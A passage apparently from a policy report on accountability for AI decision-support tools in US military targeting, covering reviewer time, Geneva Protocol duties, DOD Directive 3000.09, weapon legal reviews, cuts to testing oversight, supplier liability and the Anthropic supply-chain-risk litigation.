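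Slower tracks would give reviewers more time on the targets where a mistake could do most harm. With 20 reviewers over 24 hours, the headquarters has 480 hours of review time. If it gives two hours each to the 100 riskiest targets, the other 900 still get almost 19 minutes each. The hard part is choosing the 100. The school in Minab had a military label, so sorting by label would have put it on the fast track. Sorting by the age of the evidence and the distance to the nearest homes would have been more likely to catch it. The Lieber Institute thinks that time requirements and similar safeguards may help but are unlikely to be enough, because wrong assumptions enter a system long before anyone reviews its output.

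### Where the saved time goes

The best argument that faster staff work can protect civilians is that it leaves more time for review, even if the software becomes no more accurate. But commanders may prefer to use that time to work on more targets.

Shereshevsky expects AI to produce more targets. In his example, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the reviewers have 2,000 hours a year between them, the time for each target falls from 20 hours to less than 7 minutes. His main concern is that attacks can add up to enormous destruction even when every target is lawful. The law allows an army to attack such targets but does not require it to, and slow staff work used to be one reason armies left many of them alone.

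He and Yuval Shany have proposed stricter limits on strikes that involve an AI decision-support system. One version would make a strike presumptively unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, and another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians. He presents the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would do much less damage without the software.

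How staff use the saved time probably depends on what limits the number of strikes. If the force is short of bombs or tankers, additional nominations fall below the cut line, and the staff can spend their time examining the targets above it. If aircraft are waiting for targets, faster nomination leads to more strikes unless the commander protects the time for review, for example by approving only as many targets as reviewers can examine each day and holding the rest. Twenty reviewers who work 12 hours a day and spend an hour on each target can approve at most 240 targets a day. To match the 324 a day that American forces averaged later in the Iran campaign, the headquarters would need 27 people for each kind of review.

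## Who is responsible under law, military policy and contracts

If a strike kills civilians despite these reviews, three sets of rules help determine who is responsible. The law of armed conflict governs attacks, DOD policy governs weapons and software, and contracts set out what suppliers must deliver and what the armed forces may do with it. Most of these rules concern attacks or weapons, so they barely cover the staff papers written before an attack.

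### Duties under the law of armed conflict

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The air-defence launcher near the village meets this test, but a timber lorry normally does not. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Lawyers call this last rule proportionality, and the rules limiting attacks to military objectives and protecting civilians distinction.

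Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least, although American officials have stressed that this duty is not absolute.

Article 57 covers planning an attack as well as deciding on it, so its duties extend beyond the commander. The analyst who confirms the launcher and the specialist who chooses the bomb are helping to plan an attack. A logistics officer who estimates fuel for a road march is probably not, even if the estimate later determines which attack the commander chooses. The treaty does not define how far down the staff these duties extend.

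The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol. But the US accepts the core of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The US position has differed from the Protocol on some details. Article 52 requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school or a house is civilian. DOD's Law of War Manual rejected that presumption until 2023, when a revision directed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The change gives little protection in a case like Minab, where the database listed the site as military and the staff apparently had no doubt.

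The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, applied these rules to decision support in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it had commissioned. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use software and says it could help them meet their duty to consider all available information. But it insists that a technical indicator can never replace a judgement that the law requires of a human, such as whether a target is lawful, and that relying on a single system's output for that judgement is unlikely to be enough. A commander could therefore use a collateral damage estimate of three civilian deaths as evidence, but would still have to decide whether three deaths would be excessive for an attack on this launcher.

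States have not agreed on a more specific rule for AI. At UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, the United States and Russia had several provisions removed from a draft on autonomous weapons, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. One of the removed provisions would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The general duty in Article 57 still applies, but it does not specify what kind of check is feasible.

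### When a commander relies on a wrong staff product

The law judges commanders on the information they had at the time. The usual precedent is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal acquitted him on that charge in 1948, finding that he could honestly have believed the destruction necessary.

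Suppose a commander approves a strike on the launcher, and it turns out to be a timber lorry with a family inside. The commander could be criminally liable in two ways, the first of which is for their own decision. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, and some international judges have extended this to reckless attacks, but an honest and reasonable mistake is neither deliberate nor reckless.

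The other is command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. It broadly requires that the subordinates committed a crime or were about to, that the commander knew or should have known, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Without a subordinate's crime, the doctrine does not apply, however poor the staff work was. An analyst who carelessly confirms a wrong label does not normally commit a war crime.

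Reliance protects a commander only if it is reasonable. A commander who approved the strike after seeing a warning that the intelligence was seven years old would find it harder to argue that relying on it was reasonable. That commander might also be charged with dereliction of duty, which in American military law can be based on negligence. But ignoring a warning does not prove that the commander intended to kill civilians.

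The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade led to compensation and disciplinary action, but no criminal convictions. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The US government paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims.

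### What Directive 3000.09 covers

DOD's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. According to Toh and Ayoub (2026), the directive separates autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Their report, *The Business of Military AI*, was written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours tighter regulation.

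The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Before DOD develops one, senior officials must confirm that its design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before the weapon enters service, they must confirm that forces can use it in accordance with the law of war. They can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. In 2019, DOD disclosed that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Four years later, it declined to say whether that had changed.

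Whether the directive covers decision-support software depends on what counts as a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. This is the natural reading for a tool that only produces a list. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system mentions functions such as identifying potential targets, ranking them and presenting them to an operator. If MSS sends an approved target straight to a rocket launcher, a lawyer could argue that the software and the launcher together form such a system.

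Winning that argument would change little, because the senior review covers autonomous weapons and most semi-autonomous ones are exempt. The directive's testing and training requirements would apply, but neither would reveal whether the software had left out a better target or copied an old label.

President Joe Biden issued a separate memorandum, NSM-25, in 2024 for AI that is not part of a weapon. In Toh and Ayoub's reading, it applies to systems that identify targets, but the weapons directive applies instead when those systems also carry out strikes. The memorandum treats some uses as high-impact, such as classifying a person as a terrorist, and requires agencies to test them and assess their effects. Agencies can waive these safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waivers without limit. The Trump administration was still considering changes in March 2026, and it is unclear how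 much of the memorandum applies today.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers might find, for example, that a new bomb scatters fragments too widely for use in towns. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

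American policy refers to weapons and weapon systems, which is narrower than the treaty's wording. A program that ranks targets does not injure anyone by itself, so an acquisition lawyer could reasonably conclude that it needs no review. But a system that changes which targets an army can find, and how quickly it attacks them, may well change the army's method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want reviews of decision-support software to be mandatory.

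A legal review before purchase would also have limits, because the supplier may replace the language model inside the software a few months later. Lawyers would need to decide which updates require a new review, which is usually simpler for a bomb because software updates do not change its explosive charge.

A 2026 DOD memorandum on counter-drone weapons presses the department's lawyers to work faster, calling for legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's announcement. The memorandum does not cover decision-support software, but it suggests how DOD might approach legal reviews of such software if it started requiring them.

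### How the rules apply to three tools

The table applies these rules to three kinds of tool discussed so far. The entries are interpretations, and lawyers could dispute several of them.

| Tool | Law of armed conflict | Directive 3000.09 | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget agent | Imposes no direct duty on the person drafting a budget | Does not apply | Covers the bomb, not the budget that pays for it |
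| Course-of-action tool | Binds planners when their plan includes attacks | Does not apply while the tool only produces plans | Probably unnecessary under US policy, arguable under Article 36 |
| Target recommender | Binds the people who use its output to plan or approve an attack | Does not apply to a list alone, might apply if the software forms part of a weapon system | Arguable under both |

The budget agent is the furthest from any legal duty, but its errors can affect what the law later requires of commanders. They must take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the weapons they have. If a pricing error leaves a force short of guided bombs, a commander several years later may have no precise weapon for a target near houses. The commander would still have to cancel a disproportionate attack, but using a less precise bomb in a proportionate one could be lawful.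 In that case, the comptroller whose mistake made it necessary would not be responsible under the law of war.

Planners remain bound by rules that a course-of-action tool may not account for. COA-GPT's published scoring, for example, did not count civilians. A planner who used that score in a real operation would have to consider civilians separately, and a high score would not be a defence for failing to do so.

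The law clearly requires someone to verify the launcher before attacking it, but no published DOD directive specifies how well the target recommender must perform before staff may use it, or how often it must be tested afterwards.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave DOD 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also orders an annual review of the directive and a new policy on AI in national security systems, and it holds commanders at every level personally accountable (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how DOD would limit the risks if the updated directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

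The deadline fell in early September, but according to Adevărul, officials were still revising the directive later that month. DOD did not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. An update could extend the directive to decision-support software, but NSPM-11 does not appear to require this.

Congress has mostly added reporting and assessment measures. Since 2025 it has required DOD to tell the defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, for which weapons, and why. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, passed in December 2025, set up a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* credits the act with making the governance of national security AI a matter for legislation as well as presidential policy. But Congress left the waivers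 in NSM-25 unchanged.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stronger rules in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that would let operators supervise and stop a system, and have the system record the data and logic behind target selection. DOD would also have to log failures and near misses. Whether the rules would apply to MSS depends on how the final law defines the systems it covers. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to DOD.

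Several Democrats had separate bills, including Senator Elissa Slotkin, who sponsored the AI Guardrails Act. The Senate committee drew mostly on one by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. None of these proposals appears to have become law yet. Congress still seemed to be negotiating the 2027 act in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As one of the framework's main supporters, Reed would then be well placed to revive it if it fails this year.

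### Testers, auditors and civilian-harm staff

Someone also has to check whether people follow the rules. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees testing of major weapons, including some that use a lot of AI. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the office's staff and ended its contractor support, leaving it to oversee 268 systems. War on the Rocks reports that he gave the office seven days to make the cuts in May 2025, and that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. DOD's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

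Hegseth justified the cuts in 2025 by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office. He expected them to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the office's work may have duplicated the armed services' own equipment tests. But the services want their own programmes to succeed, and the office is valuable because it is independent of the programmes it assesses.

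Toh and Ayoub say that DOD has also curtailed efforts to reduce civilian harm, for example by cutting the number of specialists at Central Command from ten to one. The department's process for investigating civilian deaths does not address AI's role in decisions, so an investigator could establish that a building had the wrong label without asking why the software had ranked it so highly.

The GAO's October report gives a small sample of what happens inside AI projects. It surveyed officials from ten projects out of more than 300, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports three of the results:

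- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said its requirements were not aligned with DOD's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment.

Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The six that identified risks could be a good sign, because a careful team should identify them. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because a model's accuracy can fall after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a department instruction. DOD agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify the oversight body's duties and address its staff shortage.

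DOD may also depend on suppliers for the evidence it needs. In a 2022 review cited by Toh and Ayoub, the Defense Innovation Unit found that contractors often omitted basic details about their algorithms from its responsible AI worksheets. It concluded that DOD lacked the staff and tools to check compliance. DOD also hired Scale AI, one of its suppliers of language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Scale knows the technology well, but it has a financial interest in how strict the tests are.

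### What suppliers answer for

After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in MSS or for finding faults in it, which leaves both responsibilities with its military customers. This division is reasonable for a label that the DIA entered, because Palantir could not know what had happened to a building in southern Iran. It is less convincing for features the company designed, such as how clearly the screen shows an entry's date or whether a user can approve a target without opening a warning.

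People harmed by a strike are unlikely to get an American court to rule on who is responsible. The families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, holding that the law bars suits over wartime combat activities against both the government and the manufacturers.

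DOD can still hold a supplier to its contract, but it has much less to enforce if the contract only promises working software. It could require a minimum accuracy under stated conditions, access for outside testers and prompt notice of faults, and could withhold payment if the company fails to deliver. Toh and Ayoub recommend that DOD negotiate enough rights to data on commercial systems to audit them.

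### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also try to limit what the armed forces do with their products. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, held a $200 million DOD contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It had agreed to drop all its restrictions on military use except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare".

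In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to describe what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March DOD's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors also may not use Claude in their work for the department.

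The government argues that armed forces cannot depend on a product whose maker may prevent it from doing a lawful task. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so a commander might discover one during an operation. DOD also argues that the law, rather than a company's usage policy, should set the limits on military operations. Anthropic says that it applied its restrictions openly and in good faith, and that officials punished it for its views on AI safety.

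Two courts have ruled on the supply chain label under different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the label issued under one of them, because that law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced contract terms. She also found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

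On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other version two to one. That law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training restrictions into Claude qualified. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge did not think the law covers a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions.

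Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending and the ban remained in force. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

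### Whether a contract limit reaches staff work

Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare probably does not cover most of the work described here. A budget agent does not carry out attacks, a course-of-action tool leaves the choice to a commander, and a target recommender falls outside the limit if a person approves each strike. The Brennan Center reports that the military used Claude in MSS to speed up target analysis, generate other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. A ban on autonomous weapons would allow all of these uses.

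Anthropic could therefore have won the dispute without changing how Claude summarised reports about the launcher. The company's ban on mass surveillance might affect some staff work, such as an estimate based on bulk data about Americans, but it would rarely matter in planning strikes abroad. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) argues that the public argument over lethal autonomy has obscured a deeper risk that everyday AI tools may weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction.

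A contract could cover staff work if it described particular tasks. It could require every summary used in a target folder to link to its original reports, or forbid using the software to rank people as targets. The supplier would struggle to check compliance on classified networks, and "any lawful use" terms rule out the ban on ranking, though perhaps not the requirement to link to reports. Training the model to refuse to rank people as targets would be easier to enforce, but could count as manipulation under the September ruling.

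There is a good democratic argument for leaving such limits to the government, which, unlike a company, answers to voters. But requiring use to be "lawful" does little to restrain decision-support software while so few laws address it. Congress could fix this by writing the limits into law, without giving suppliers a veto.

### Too many people to hold one responsible

Critics of AI in targeting argue that it divides responsibility among so many people that nobody can be held to account. The farm with the "rocket lorries", where a model's summary of a patrol's report left out the villager's doubt, is a useful test of this argument. Suppose that an analyst copied the summary, a lawyer relied on the analyst, the commander relied on both, and the strike killed a family. The patrol did nothing wrong. The developer can say that the analyst should have opened the original report, and the analyst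 can say that there were forty reports to read in an hour. Each person is at most slightly at fault, and the law does not combine several people's small faults to convict one of them.

The ICRC maintains that responsibility always stays with humans, but accepts that the way people use AI decision support systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. Toh and Ayoub criticise Directive 3000.09 for giving no guidance on how to divide responsibility between operators, commanders and developers, even for the weapons it covers.

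Military officers usually reply that the commander who approves a strike is always responsible for it. Commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their command does. NSPM-11 takes the same position. This is a serious argument because a commander must at least explain the decision to superiors, and can lose a post or a promotion without having committed a crime. Headquarters also divided work among many people long before AI, and armed forces still found ways to discipline officers.

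But the reply works better for discipline than for criminal law, where the commander who reasonably trusted the summary has a good defence. It may also misplace the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they could barely control fails. Dismissing the commander would satisfy a demand for accountability, but the model would still leave doubts out of the summaries it gives the next commander.

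Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose rewriting Directive 3000.09 to cover decision-support software. They would require a named person to be accountable for each engagement, and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If that meant four reviews for each of 1,000 targets, twenty reviewers working around the clock for a day would have about seven minutes per review. The rule would therefore require more staff or fewer targets. They also want purchasing standards that require suppliers to declare how far people can interpret their models, and more money for testing before the team set up under the 2026 act finishes its assessment framework.

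Naming a responsible person helps only if that person can see the evidence and refuse the strike. Otherwise, the rule would formalise the crumple zone. DOD could reduce this risk by also naming people earlier in the chain, according to what each can check. The office that maintains a database entry would answer for its date and source, the programme office for testing each new version of the model, and the supplier for disclosing known faults. The commander would answer for the decision to attack, including any warning overridden. In the farm case, the programme office would then have a duty to find out why the model omitted the villager's doubt, even if no one had committed a crime.
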